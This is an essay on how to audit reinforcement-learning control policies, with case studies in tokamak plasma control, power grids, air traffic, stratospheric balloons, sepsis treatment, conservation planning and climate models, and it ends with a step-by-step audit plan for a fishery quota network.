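In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues used learned policies to control 18 coils on DIII-D, an American tokamak, 4,000 times a second. They tested these policies at the end of experiments run for other purposes, so a failure would do little harm. A separate, faster controller for the plasma's vertical position could also stay on. In one experiment the operators switched it off partway through, and the policy performed just as well. Over 11 experiments with the later policies, the average error in the plasma's boundary was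 mostly below 1.2 cm, but the height of the X-point, where the boundary crosses itself, was typically off by about 4 cm. These figures cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each run, to leave out sudden changes.

An earlier DIII-D test was more informative because it went beyond the training conditions. With more heating than in the reference experiment, the policy kept the plasma's centre on target, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall, which a check of the centre alone would have missed.

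Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, tried a learned policy because 95 of 251 recent experiments on their machine had ended in disruptions, 77% of them caused by loss of vertical control. The policy took over from the standard controller for a preset period in more than ten experiments. In seven of these, they compared 100 milliseconds under the standard controller with the next 100 under the policy. Both usually kept the average error between 1 and 5 millimetres, and the policy used less coil voltage in all seven.

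The standard controller always went first, so any steady change in the plasma could have biased the comparison. In one experiment, the plasma current began to fall while the policy was in control, and the vertical position became visibly less steady. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the plasma and the model used in training. They don't count large movements after the policy's period ended. An auditor should also examine those, because the standard controller has to start from whatever state the policy leaves. The number of trials is also small, and even 11 independent successes would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 24% (the 95% upper bound).

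Simulation can supply many more trials. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, tested a policy on 1,024 simulated start-ups of EAST, a Chinese tokamak, spread evenly over 11 target settings. The policy brought the plasma into the required configuration in 86% of cases and held it there to the end in 58%. For the highest third of target currents, it held the plasma to the end in only 28%. From these results, the researchers derived a simple rule for when the policy is likely to reach the configuration:

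plasma radius in cm > 0.204 × current in kiloamperes − 37.8

At 350 kiloamperes, the radius has to exceed about 34 cm. An operator can use this rule to decide when to leave the network switched off, though it doesn't describe how the network works. The researchers believe many of the failed targets were physically unreachable, so the rule may partly describe the machine's limits rather than the policy's.

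### Learning from past experiments

Physics simulators can't reliably predict how a plasma's temperature and rotation vary from its centre to its edge. Sonker, Hu and colleagues therefore trained a predictive model on records of about 16,000 DIII-D experiments and used it to train their policy (*Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, 2026).

The researchers found that the records differed from the measurements a policy would receive in use. The records contain smooth measurements that software reconstructs after each experiment, while a running controller gets noisier ones. They trained another network to convert the smooth measurements into the noisier kind. In simulated tests with realistic measurements, the typical rotation score improved from −1,032 to −405, where zero is perfect.

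Sonker and colleagues then tried the policy on the machine twice. The typical error was 20% of the average target for rotation and 52% for temperature. The temperature was too high by 0.56 kiloelectronvolts on average, against a target of about 1.4. They call these tests demonstrations and make no statistical claim.

### What explanation added in fusion

In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) partly restored the readable step that the TCV network had removed. Their DIII-D network has an extra output, used in training, that estimates how far eight points on the plasma's boundary are from their targets. Engineers can compare this estimate with the standard reconstruction. As with a probe, an accurate estimate doesn't show that the network's commands depend on it.

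The researchers also used the extra output to rank the sensors by gradient. Their other tests give an auditor more direct evidence about broken sensors. They switched off a random 30% of the magnetic sensors in each training episode, then tested the policy in simulation with the sensors that had failed at DIII-D disabled. They also ran it in a second, independent simulator and for two manoeuvres on DIII-D itself.

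Sonker and colleagues' policy turned on microwave heating when the plasma was rotating too slowly. They suggest it had learned that this heating lowers the plasma's density and hence its inertia, so the plasma spins faster. The recorded measurements fit this explanation, but they would also fit others. Atrey and colleagues tested this kind of claim in Breakout by moving the tunnel. The equivalent test here would be to change the density in the learned model and see whether the heating command changes.

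Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, calculated Shapley values for a network that predicts tearing modes, a type of plasma instability. In an experiment on DIII-D, the control system redirected the microwave beams when the predicted risk was high. The predictions were right in 9 of 11 runs, and the redirected beams prevented the instability under conditions that had previously produced it.

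However, the published scores explain a second network, not the original. Overall pressure and heating power had dominated the original network's scores, so the researchers trained another network without those inputs and analysed that. This is reasonable for learning about plasma physics, but an auditor couldn't use the scores to explain the decisions made during the experiment. Both networks also only predict instability, so their scores wouldn't explain a control policy.

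### Power grids

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, a paper for a 2025 Italian conference, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini report a way to make training safer. Despite the title, they leave explanation to future work.

The researchers tested their method on a simulated grid with six substations, where the policy adjusts the generators' output. The grid is part of a benchmark they helped develop with grid operators, in which a policy typically acts every five minutes for a month, or about 8,600 times. During training, they record the situations in which the policy's actions made the grid unstable, and they restart some later episodes from those situations. In 50 runs per method, this gave higher rewards and fewer lines loaded above 95% of capacity.

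Restarting from dangerous states gives a policy more training in those states, but only in the ones the developer has found. The single-species fishery network probably had a similar problem, with too little training at very low stock sizes.

An auditor should also look at how the reward balances safety against cost. Overloaded lines and the cost of changing generators' output each have a weight of 0.5, and the researchers chose the weights by trying several combinations. Weights that work well in training may not match the trade-off a grid operator would accept.

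Marzari and colleagues plan to use counterfactual states as explanations. The only grid explanation described so far is the tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled, and its output often differed from that of the network it was meant to explain. Explanations could be more useful for the grid than for a tokamak because an engineer has five minutes to accept or reject a recommendation. A grid company could test whether they help with the kind of trial suggested earlier for fishery advisers, comparing decisions made with and without explanations.

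### A saliency map for air traffic

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) did use an explanation method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, but in a much simpler setting. One simulated aircraft crosses a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, with no other traffic and a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the policy turns the aircraft 5 degrees left, 5 degrees right or not at all.

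The network receives six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The saliency score of an input is the gradient of the highest action value with respect to that input. In the sample episode, the aircraft went around the zone and reached its target. The zone's coordinates scored highest as the aircraft passed it, and the target distance scored highest near the end. Mehmeti and colleagues conclude that the policy's priority shifts from safety to reaching the target.

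The zone's centre never moves in this simulation, so the network never learned to respond to a different location. The centre's coordinates can still get a high gradient score, just as the "done" input ranked first in the taxi networks. The distance to the target has a similar problem, because the target is also fixed and the distance can change only when the aircraft's coordinates do.

The score also measures the effect on an action's value, not on which action the policy chooses. If moving the zone one mile lowered the values of all three turns by 40 points, the zone would get a high score, but the policy would choose the same turn. An auditor interested in the choice should use the difference in value between the best two turns.

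A more direct test would be to move the zone and see whether the aircraft avoids it in its new position. Mehmeti and colleagues don't report such a test or a success rate over many episodes. Their study shows that software can produce a plausible account of a flight as it unfolds, but not that the account is correct or would help an air traffic controller.

Engineers proved action rules for the collision-avoidance networks described earlier, while other aviation researchers have judged performance. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), cited in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026), tested air-traffic agents with people in the loop under a regulated assessment framework. A regulator could compare results from such an assessment with those of human controllers.

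### Balloons in the stratosphere

In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to steer balloons built to provide internet access from the stratosphere. These balloons have no engine and change direction by moving up or down into a wind that blows the right way, so the policy can only choose to rise, sink or stay. It receives 1,099 numbers, most of which describe the wind at different heights and how uncertain each estimate is.

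*Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* cites a project that trained a policy to steer balloons as an example of learning from simulated experience. The simulator replayed reconstructions of past winds, with random variations added because forecasts miss much of the detail. In 39 days of flights over the Pacific, balloons under the learned policy stayed within 50 km of their assigned position 79% of the time, compared with 72% under the existing controller.

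The evidence for this policy came from the flight comparison, not from an explanation of its decisions. Because a balloon hardly affects the wind, developers can also test any policy in the simulator by replaying past winds, even if the policy would have flown the balloon somewhere else. They can't test a treatment policy this way with hospital records, because a patient's condition on the second day depends partly on the treatment given on the first.

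### Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and with drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but disagree about the best doses. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on intensive-care records to choose both doses every four hours. They estimated that the learned policy could reduce deaths in hospital by up to 3.6%, from a baseline of 13.7%.

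The researchers estimated the policy's return from the records, without using the policy to treat any patients. They then converted that estimate into a death rate using the relationship between return and mortality among patients treated by doctors. Judging a policy on data that other decision-makers generated is called *off-policy evaluation*.

The basic method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen. Each patient's weight is

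w = product over all decisions of π(a | s) / b(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy would choose the treatment the patient received, and b(a | s) is the probability that doctors would. The estimated death rate is the weighted average over all patients. Raghu and colleagues used a refined version that combines such weights with a model of the expected return.

The weights can leave very few patients who contribute to the estimate. If a policy always recommends one treatment, doctors choose it half the time, and a patient's care involves ten decisions, only one patient in 1,024 will have received the recommended treatment throughout. In a set of 10,000 records, that is about ten people. With a death rate of 13.7%, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points, three times the claimed improvement. A model of the expected return can reduce this error, but then the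 estimate depends on the model being right.

More records would reduce the random error but wouldn't correct for information that doctors had and the records lack. In an invented example, two equally large groups of patients look identical in the records, but doctors at the bedside can usually tell which are sicker:

| Group | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Share given the drug |
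|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 30% | 25% | 80% |
| Less sick | 10% | 5% | 20% |

The drug saves five patients in every hundred in both groups. But most of the patients who received it were sicker, so the records show a death rate of 21% with the drug and 14% without it. A policy learned from these records would withhold the drug from everyone and predict a death rate of 14%. The true rate would be 20%, compared with 15% if everyone received the drug.

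The same problem affects a simpler check. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations. In the invented example, a policy that never gives the drug would pass this check, with 14% mortality where doctors agreed with it and 21% where they didn't. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed on real records that policies that gave no treatment or chose doses at random also appeared to do well on this kind of comparison. They also warned that a few patients can dominate the weighted estimates.

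The policy in the 2018 study was easier to inspect than any of the tokamak networks because it was a table that recommended one of 25 dose combinations for each of 750 patient groups. Komorowski and colleagues also checked which measurements best predicted its recommendations and found them clinically sensible. But a policy can rely on sensible measurements and still recommend the wrong dose, as the invented policy does when it withholds a useful drug.

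### Where the confidence came from

| Project | Accurate simulator | Repeatable trials | Fast feedback | Independent fallback | Explanation used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV plasma shape (Degrave and colleagues) | Yes, outside known weak areas | Yes, on the machine | Milliseconds | Advised for tokamaks that can't tolerate disruptions | None |
| DIII-D plasma shape (Subbotin and colleagues) | Yes, less so with extra heating | Yes, on the machine | Milliseconds | Separate vertical controller available | None |
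| EXL-50U vertical position (Xing and colleagues) | Yes, less so as the current fell | More than ten | Milliseconds | Standard controller outside a preset period | None |
| DIII-D temperature and rotation (Sonker and colleagues) | Learned from records | Two | Milliseconds | Policy took over only partway through | Untested account of one action |
| Power grid (Marzari and colleagues) | Small test grid | In simulation only | In simulation only | Not needed in simulation | Planned |
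| Air traffic (Mehmeti and colleagues) | Highly simplified | One sample episode shown | In simulation only | Not needed in simulation | Saliency map |
| Balloons (Bellemare and colleagues) | Past winds with added variation | 39 days of flights | Minutes to hours | Existing controller available | None |
| Sepsis (Komorowski and colleagues) | No | No | Days to months | Doctors made every decision | Importance of each measurement |

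The plasma-shape and balloon projects had the best evidence that their policies worked, and they used no explanation method. Their developers could run the policy on real equipment, measure the result soon afterwards and try again, and they could tolerate a failure. The air-traffic and sepsis projects presented explanations but had much weaker evidence that their policies worked.

This is a small set of published projects, and researchers seldom publish controllers that fail. The pattern also doesn't show that explanations are useless, since developers who can't run trials have more reason to look for other evidence. However, no explanation in these projects made up for missing trials. The sepsis policy had a readable table and sensible inputs, but nobody could tell from either whether it would save lives.

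## How far the tools transfer to ecosystems

Fishery managers, like the sepsis researchers, have records of past decisions and a simulator of uncertain accuracy, and they can't run the same year twice. Their policies are no harder to inspect than policies for machines, since a network with two inputs takes the same few thousand queries whether the inputs describe a lake or a motor. Rules about what a policy does with a few measured inputs therefore transfer to ecosystems almost unchanged. Predicting how the fish will respond is much harder, so guarantees about outcomes hold only as far as the ecosystem model is accurate.

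### Why ecosystems are harder to predict

The variables in an ecosystem affect one another, so a rule that looks safe for one species can starve another, as happened to the unfished predator in the three-species study. Managers measure few of these variables, and not very accurately. They also get feedback slowly. A policy that sets one quota a year would take 10,000 years to make as many decisions as the network on the TCV tokamak made in a second.

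With so little data, several models can fit equally well. In an invented example, a fishery has always left between 550 and 750 tonnes of fish in the water. One model of the stock is the familiar one:

growth = 0.5 × s × (1 − s/1,000)

The other has a threshold at 100 tonnes:

growth = s × (s − 100) × (875 − s) / 650,000

| Tonnes left after fishing | Growth, first model | Growth, threshold model |
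|---|---|---|
| 750 | 94 | 94 |
| 650 | 114 | 124 |
| 550 | 124 | 124 |
| 200 | 80 | 21 |
| 80 | 37 | −2 |

Within the observed range, the models differ by at most about 10 tonnes a year. A typical survey error of 10% is about 65 tonnes in that range, so ten years of data would probably not show which model is right. But in the threshold model, a stock below 100 tonnes dies out even if nobody fishes.

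The policy described earlier catches a quarter of the stock, or nothing if the stock is below 200 tonnes. Starting from 650 tonnes, the stock settles at about 444 tonnes in the first model but falls below 200 tonnes within ten years in the threshold model.

A threshold like this is a *tipping point*, and it can move. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues used a single-species model with a high stable stock, a low stable stock and a threshold between them. As predators become more numerous, the threshold rises towards the high stock until the two meet and disappear, leaving only the low one, and a fishery could pass every test for years before that happens.

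Other conditions change more gradually. The United States Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting limits since 1995 by comparing population models with new counts and giving more weight to those that predict best. According to *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, the population model leaves out climate change, and this omission is beginning to limit the method's usefulness. Reweighting can't help much if every model in the set omits the same cause.

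### A ten-year trial can miss the year that matters

In the simulated walleye fishery, a year of exceptional breeding has a 2.5% chance. The chance that a ten-year field trial contains no such year is

0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

so the trial has a 78% chance of missing the event on which the network's trophy-fishing strategy depends. Even a pulse during the trial may come too late, because only half the fish are exposed to anglers by age five. The chance of a pulse in the first five years is about 12%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one pulse, the trial would have to last 119 years.

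Using more lakes could help. Alberta manages about 30 walleye lakes under the same special licence, according to Montealegre-Mora and colleagues. If pulses occurred independently in each lake, we would expect seven or eight pulses in a ten-year trial on all 30. But if the same warm spring produces a pulse in every lake, 30 lakes provide little more information than one. The auditor can look in past surveys for lakes that had strong generations in different years.

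A change in how often pulses occur would be even harder to detect. If a warmer climate reduced the yearly chance of a pulse from 2.5% to 1%, the same spawning stock would produce about 18% fewer young fish on average. But the chance of no pulse in 50 years is 28% at the old frequency and 61% at the new one, so even a 50-year record without a pulse would be weak evidence of a change.

### Choosing protected areas with CAPTAIN

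CAPTAIN is a program that learns which areas to protect on a limited budget. In *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) trained it in simulated landscapes where species breed, spread and die as human disturbance and temperatures increase. They tested each policy on 250 landscapes with different species and patterns of change.

With a full survey at every step, the policy saved 26% more species on average than protecting areas at random. The gain was 24.9% when the surveys recorded only which species were present, with some errors, and 20% with a single perfect survey at the start. Repeated surveys, even with errors, therefore worked better than one perfect survey, at least in this simulator.

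The choice of reward had a larger effect. A policy rewarded for the total area it protected chose the cheapest land and protected 27.6% more cells than random selection, but lost 13.6% more species. An auditor who checked only how much area was protected would have approved the policy. Counting the species inside reserves can also mislead. In one landscape, the protected areas contained 447 species, but only 421 survived to the end of the simulation, because protection doesn't stop climate change.

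Silvestro and colleagues compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, the most widely used planning software. CAPTAIN lost fewer species than Marxan in 64% of the landscapes when both selected all areas at once, and did better in 77% when both could add areas one at a time.

They also applied CAPTAIN to 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, with the island divided into 22,394 squares. The goal was to cover at least 10% of every species' range within the budget. CAPTAIN achieved this in 68% of its runs, and Marxan in at most 2%. Anyone with the maps can verify this result, because it concerns only which squares the policy chose. It will take decades to learn whether the trees survive there.

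In November 2026, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Value*, reported tests of a newer version on 583 marine species around New Zealand. They compared several training methods with the same budget of 17,000 cells:

| Training method | Near threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Original method, 1,000 cells per step | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 |
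| Original method, 50 cells per step | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| PPO | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO that learns the spread of returns | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, trained only on the worst quarter of episodes | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The numbers are the program's own projections of how many species fall in each risk category. PPO cleared the endangered category, and the researchers first thought this was because it assigns credit to individual decisions. When they retrained the original method with the same smaller steps, it cleared the category too. An auditor should expect this kind of control experiment whenever a developer credits a result to a new algorithm.

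The researchers tested each policy under ten random patterns of disturbance, and each policy's species counts were identical across all ten. They acknowledge that the disturbances were too mild and that all ten used the same climate scenario. Ten passes therefore give an auditor no more evidence than one. Before counting passes, an auditor should check that the scenarios are severe enough to change at least one policy's result.

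They conclude that training on the worst episodes brought no improvement on any measure. Their table is less clear, since the policy trained this way had fewer near-threatened and vulnerable species but two more endangered ones. It also trained on twice as many episodes per update. Each row comes from a single training run, so the differences may be due to chance.

The policies in the fourth and fifth rows each left 15 species in the three most threatened categories, yet their maps differed by 48%. As with the walleye rules that tied on yield, the score can't show why the plan closed a particular bay. The program's 340 steps also don't correspond to calendar years, so it produces no dated forecast to compare with later surveys.

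A version for restoring damaged land makes the trade-offs easier to see. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) trained five policies with different weights on carbon and biodiversity. They found that even a low-to-moderate weight on biodiversity greatly helped threatened species and only slightly reduced the carbon captured. A council needs this kind of comparison before it chooses the weights.

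An auditor should look closely at the reward, which measures the share of each species' surviving individuals that live in restored cells. A species with 100 individuals in restored cells and 900 elsewhere scores 0.1. If the 900 die, its score rises to 1. A separate rule moves species with shrinking ranges into a higher risk category, but the auditor should still report the number of surviving individuals alongside the score.

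### Policies learned in World-Earth models

World-Earth models describe the global economy and the climate together in a few equations. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, trained policies in two of them. The smaller model has three variables: excess carbon in the atmosphere (A, in gigatonnes), yearly economic output (Y) and knowledge about renewable energy (S). Without intervention, output changes at the rate

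0.03 × Y − 0.0000857 × A × Y

so the economy shrinks once A exceeds 350. Each year, the policy can slow economic growth, favour renewable energy through taxes or subsidies, do both, or do neither. It has to keep A below 345 and output above $40 trillion.

Strnad and colleagues plotted 200 successful runs and coloured each region by the action the policies mostly took there. The policies begin with both a limit on growth and energy measures, then drop the limit. If they do this when renewable knowledge is too low, the economy stays dependent on fossil fuels. The plot is a useful explanation of a whole policy, but it relies on three axes, so the method would not work for 20 age classes.

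The plot also shows a weakness in the outcome rule "never cross a limit", because two kinds of policy obey it but end up in different regions. Half of the runs were rewarded for distance from the limits and reached a region where management can stop. The other half earned a point for each year within the limits and ended up close to the economic limit with no renewable knowledge, where the policy has to intervene forever and can no longer reach the safer region.

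In the larger, seven-variable model, partly trained policies often did nothing between years 20 and 60. They stayed within the limits for about a century and then crossed the carbon limit. The researchers noticed this because they simulated up to 500 years, whereas those policies would have passed a 100-year test.

The researchers also hid variables from the policy. A policy that received only population, capital and renewable knowledge took considerably longer to learn, but eventually did about as well as one that received all seven variables. Adding random errors to the readings hurt performance more, and could reduce it massively in the more complex model. Ecosystem managers usually have to work with both missing variables and measurement errors.

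Two later studies applied explanation methods to the three-variable model. In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) calculated Shapley values for two networks over 500 stored states. A network that also received each variable's rate of change relied more on those rates than on the variables themselves. The researchers didn't test this by altering the rates and checking whether the actions changed.

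Its comparison of training methods is more useful for an audit. Four algorithms and three rewards led to clearly different policies, but all the policies that reached the good outcome began with similar actions. An auditor can likewise retrain a policy with several algorithms and rewards, then check which decisions change. Those that change probably result from the training, and the rest from the problem itself.

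Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, looked for the moments when a decision matters most. They divided the world between several policies and scored each state by how strongly the network preferred its top action:

score = highest action score − average action score

Rudd-Jones and colleagues plotted this score over 1,000 simulated runs. Two policies with the same reward both had high scores at the start. Near the end, when both chose actions consistently, one still had high scores and the other had much lower ones. Yet Strnad and colleagues had found that in the single-policy version, the choice of action hardly matters near the end of a successful run. The score measures a network's confidence, which can be high even when the decision makes no difference. Rudd-Jones and colleagues question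 whether the plots make the policies more explainable.

Comparable studies of learned policies for reservoirs, irrigation, fire, forests or fisheries are hard to find, though hydrologists and foresters may be publishing them under different terms. The evidence on the fishery policies described in earlier sections comes from querying the policies directly and simulating their performance.

### What survives of each tool

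*Direct queries* transfer well when the policy has few inputs, but auditors can't assume that past readings cover future ones. Even if the lake's biomass has never fallen below 0.8 kilograms per hectare, an auditor should query the policy at 0.2, because the climate may reduce biomass to that level.

Even a policy for a whole region can be easy to query. The restoration policy ranks thousands of cells, but it scores each one separately with the same small network, which has 16 inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and about 62 parameters. Each cell's score depends on only three weighted sums of the inputs, so an auditor can calculate those sums and plot the whole policy with a few thousand queries. Silvestro and colleagues found no significant improvement with a larger network, which is a good reason for a developer to start small.

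Attributions are unreliable when readings depend on one another, as ecological readings usually do. The choice of comparison states also matters more when conditions drift. Strnad and colleagues noticed that the memory their policy learned from came to contain mostly late years, although the early decisions mattered most. Shapley values averaged over such a memory would mostly describe the years when little was at stake. Attributions still help an auditor decide which inputs to test.

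Tools that show which inputs a network relies on are a poor guide to what an agency should measure. A network may rely heavily on atmospheric carbon even though another network does equally well without it. An agency can find out whether a survey is worth its cost by retraining the policy without that survey and comparing the results.

*Surrogate policies* depend on the states used to fit them. Qian and colleagues fit theirs to every state that the trained policy visits, which keeps a surrogate faithful to the policy's usual behaviour, but the usual states shift as the climate changes. Suppose a surrogate tree matches a policy network in 99% of states at normal biomass and 60% at low biomass. If 2% of years have low biomass, overall fidelity is 98%. If that share rises to 30%, fidelity falls to 87%, even though the tree and network are unchanged. Deploying the tree instead of the network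 avoids this problem.

*Explanations by consequences* are the most vulnerable to disagreement between models. After a bad year leaves a stock of 200 tonnes, an agency might explain a closure by saying that the stock will grow by 80 tonnes, but in the threshold model it will grow by only 21. The agency can still rely on comparisons that hold in every plausible model, and it should report the range of forecasts instead of a single figure.

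*Bias tests* transfer if the simulator represents the groups being compared. A single-stock model has no villages and no other species, so it can't show how a policy affects them. In the 2022 CAPTAIN study, the species that went extinct under the best policy tended to have small ranges, small populations and limited resilience, so an auditor could report results separately for rare species. Each group's results also depend on judgements made before training. *Artificial Intelligence in Aquatic Biodiversity Research*, a systematic review, notes that conservation plans are sensitive to subjective target weights, goals and cost assumptions. The auditor should vary these and check whether the same group always does worst.

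Proofs of action rules transfer almost completely, because they depend only on the network and its inputs, not on how the ecosystem behaves. For the restoration policy, a useful rule would be that adding a critically endangered species to a cell never lowers the cell's score when the other inputs stay the same. This should be easy to check, because the network has only 62 parameters.

Proofs of outcomes fail when the model has the wrong form, however wide a range of parameter values they cover. The earlier proof for the policy that catches a quarter of the stock covered every growth rate from 0.45 to 0.60, but it doesn't cover the threshold model, in which a stock of 200 tonnes falls to 158 after one year of fishing.

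*Shields* that calculate risk from a model have the same weakness. A shield that directly limits the action is much more dependable. In the New Zealand study, a separate constraint keeps the plan within budget whatever the network outputs. A fishery agency can cap the quota in the same way. The cap applies even if every stock model is wrong, but a quota within the cap may still be unsafe.

### Comparing harvest rules across several models

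Fisheries scientists have long had to choose harvest rules without knowing which model of a fish stock is right. In management strategy evaluation, they simulate each candidate rule, along with errors in the survey data, in several models of the stock. They usually choose the objectives with fishers and other interested groups.

Here are three rules in the two invented models, with a perfect survey and a starting stock of 650 tonnes:

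| Rule | Long-run yearly catch, first model | Long-run yearly catch, threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave 500 tonnes | 125 | 115 |
| Catch 25%, close below 200 tonnes | 111 | about 13 |
| Catch 15%, close below 200 tonnes | 114 | 119 |

The three rules look fairly similar in the first model, but in the threshold model the 25% rule keeps the stock near 200 tonnes, and the fishery opens only about one year in four. The agency can therefore reject that rule without knowing which model is right.

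This procedure suits learned policies because it needs only a policy's actions. An agency can add a network to the table as a fourth rule. But the developer probably trained the network in one of the models, so its result in that model will look better than it should. A fair test requires models that neither the developer nor the training program has used.

The method's main limit is that it can only choose among rules that analysts thought of. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues point out that good harvest rules are often counterintuitive and analysts usually consider only rules based on total biomass. Reinforcement learning searches a far larger space, since even ten possible quotas a year for 20 years give 10²⁰ sequences. A developer can use reinforcement learning to discover a strategy, such as waiting for a big generation to grow, then write it as a short rule and evaluate it alongside the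 analysts' rules.

The models also need to differ in ways that matter. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* describes proposals for managing the horseshoe crab harvest in Delaware Bay, where red knots, a migrating shorebird, declined steeply after the harvest grew in the 1990s. The proposals include both species and a wider choice of actions, but consider only two competing models. If both models are wrong in the same direction, comparing them gives managers false confidence.

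### Decision models small enough to read

Some ecologists simplify the decision problem before solving it, so that managers can read the solution. Ferrer-Mestres, Chadès and colleagues call one version a K-MDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) lists states, actions and the chance of moving from each state to every other. The task is to reduce an MDP with many states to one with at most K states, whose best policy loses as little value as possible. One way is to merge states that have the same best action and nearly the same value.

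The loss from merging states depends on how the analyst defines the actions. In the invented fishery, two states are enough if the actions are "close" and "fish down to 500 tonnes". If the actions are fixed tonnages, the same rule needs many states. Suppose the analyst merges all stocks between 500 and 750 tonnes and assigns them a catch of 125 tonnes. This catch leaves the target of 500 tonnes when the stock is 625 tonnes, but only 385 when it is 510.

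K-N-MOMDPs extend the idea to problems where managers can observe some things, such as the stock, but not others, such as which model is right. K limits the number of observable states, and N limits the number of straight lines that describe how the value of a decision depends on the manager's beliefs. Each line represents one course of action.

In the example in the table above, let p be the probability that the threshold model is right, and suppose the manager won't learn more about whether it is. The expected catch is 125 − 10p from leaving 500 tonnes and 114 + 5p from catching 15%. These are equal at about p = 0.73, so with N = 2 the whole policy is to leave 500 tonnes unless the threshold model is at least 73% likely to be right. A council can understand this rule and debate the value of p.

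The Tallapoosa River, with its hydropower dam, illustrates the cost of reduction. Managers monitored several species and ecosystem indicators, along with recreation, dam revenue and seasonal temperature. The formal decision problem reduced all this to three states and four ways of releasing water. That leaves only

4³ = 81

possible policies, and each one fits on three lines. An auditor could read them all in an afternoon.

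But a policy with three states can distinguish only three situations. If one state included both years with too little water and years with water at the wrong temperature, the policy would have to treat them alike, even if they needed different releases. Five indicators with three levels each would separate such cases, but few people could understand the resulting table of 243 states. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* reports that the best way to provide suitable flow and temperature while preserving recreation was still controversial after nearly a decade. A finer model might not have settled that dispute, which was partly about values, but it could have shown each side what would be lost under the other's preferred flow.

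An auditor can run a reduced model's policy in the detailed simulator to measure how much performance the simplification loses. If the policy loses 3% of the catch and never breaks a limit, the agency should probably prefer it to a network. If the policy fails in particular years, the auditor can look for the merged states that caused the failure and split them.

### An audit plan for a stock with 20 age classes

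Suppose an agency wants a network to set quotas for a stock like the Alberta walleye, using survey biomass and mean fish weight, while the climate is changing. The steps below start with the checks that depend least on a model, so a bad policy should fail before anyone runs many simulations.

1. Read the reward, and have the agency write down its closure limit, the groups it must consider, and the risk of collapse it will accept over a stated period. *Stop if* the agency won't commit to these figures, or if the reward favours a run that ends in collapse over one that avoids it.

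2. Reproduce a past recommendation from the saved weights and survey readings, and the hidden state if the network has a memory. *Stop if* the result differs from the original, because the file under audit may not be the policy in use.

3. Prove the action rules for every possible pair of readings, from half the lowest on record to twice the highest. For a network with a memory, the proof has to cover histories of readings. *Stop if* the verifier finds a counterexample or can't finish, unless the developer adds a cap that enforces the rule.

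4. Tune several simple rules as carefully as the network, including one that uses mean weight. *Stop if* one of them performs about as well. The agency should then audit and adopt that rule.

5. Build a set of stock models that fit the past data about equally well. They should include a tipping point, declining growth, pulses with a 1% chance, 50 years without a pulse, and a survey that reads 15% too high. Keep some of the models from the developer. Check that a deliberately reckless policy fails in them, then run the network for 1,000 episodes of 50 years in each. If the agency accepts a 5% risk, 30 collapses are few enough, since the 95% upper bound is about 4%, but 45 are too many. *Stop if* any model that the data can't rule out exceeds the accepted risk, unless the stock collapses as often without fishing.

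6. Test the reasons that the agency intends to publish. If it says the network cuts the quota to protect a young generation, remove that generation in the simulator and see whether the quota rises. *Stop if* it doesn't. The agency may still have a good policy, but it would be giving a false reason for it.

7. Compare closures and catches between communities, with each lake's real survey error in the simulation. *Stop if* one community bears a much larger burden and the agency can neither justify the difference nor correct it.

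8. Run the network for five years without letting it set the quota. Record its recommendations, along with the simulator's forecast of the next survey under the quota actually used. With a 10% survey error, the average forecast error over five years should be within about 9%. *Stop if* it is larger, or if a reading falls outside the range covered in step 3. A pass is weak evidence, because five years will probably contain no pulse.

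9. Let the network set quotas, with a published precautionary rule as the fallback and a date on which permission expires. Switch to the fallback when two surveys in a row are more than 15% below forecast. If the forecasts are right, this causes a false alarm less than once in 200 years. If the stock is really 25% below forecast, two surveys will detect it about 83% of the time. *Stop if* the alarm sounds, and close the fishery if the fallback rule also failed in the model that now fits best. If the developer retrains the network, the audit starts again at step 2.
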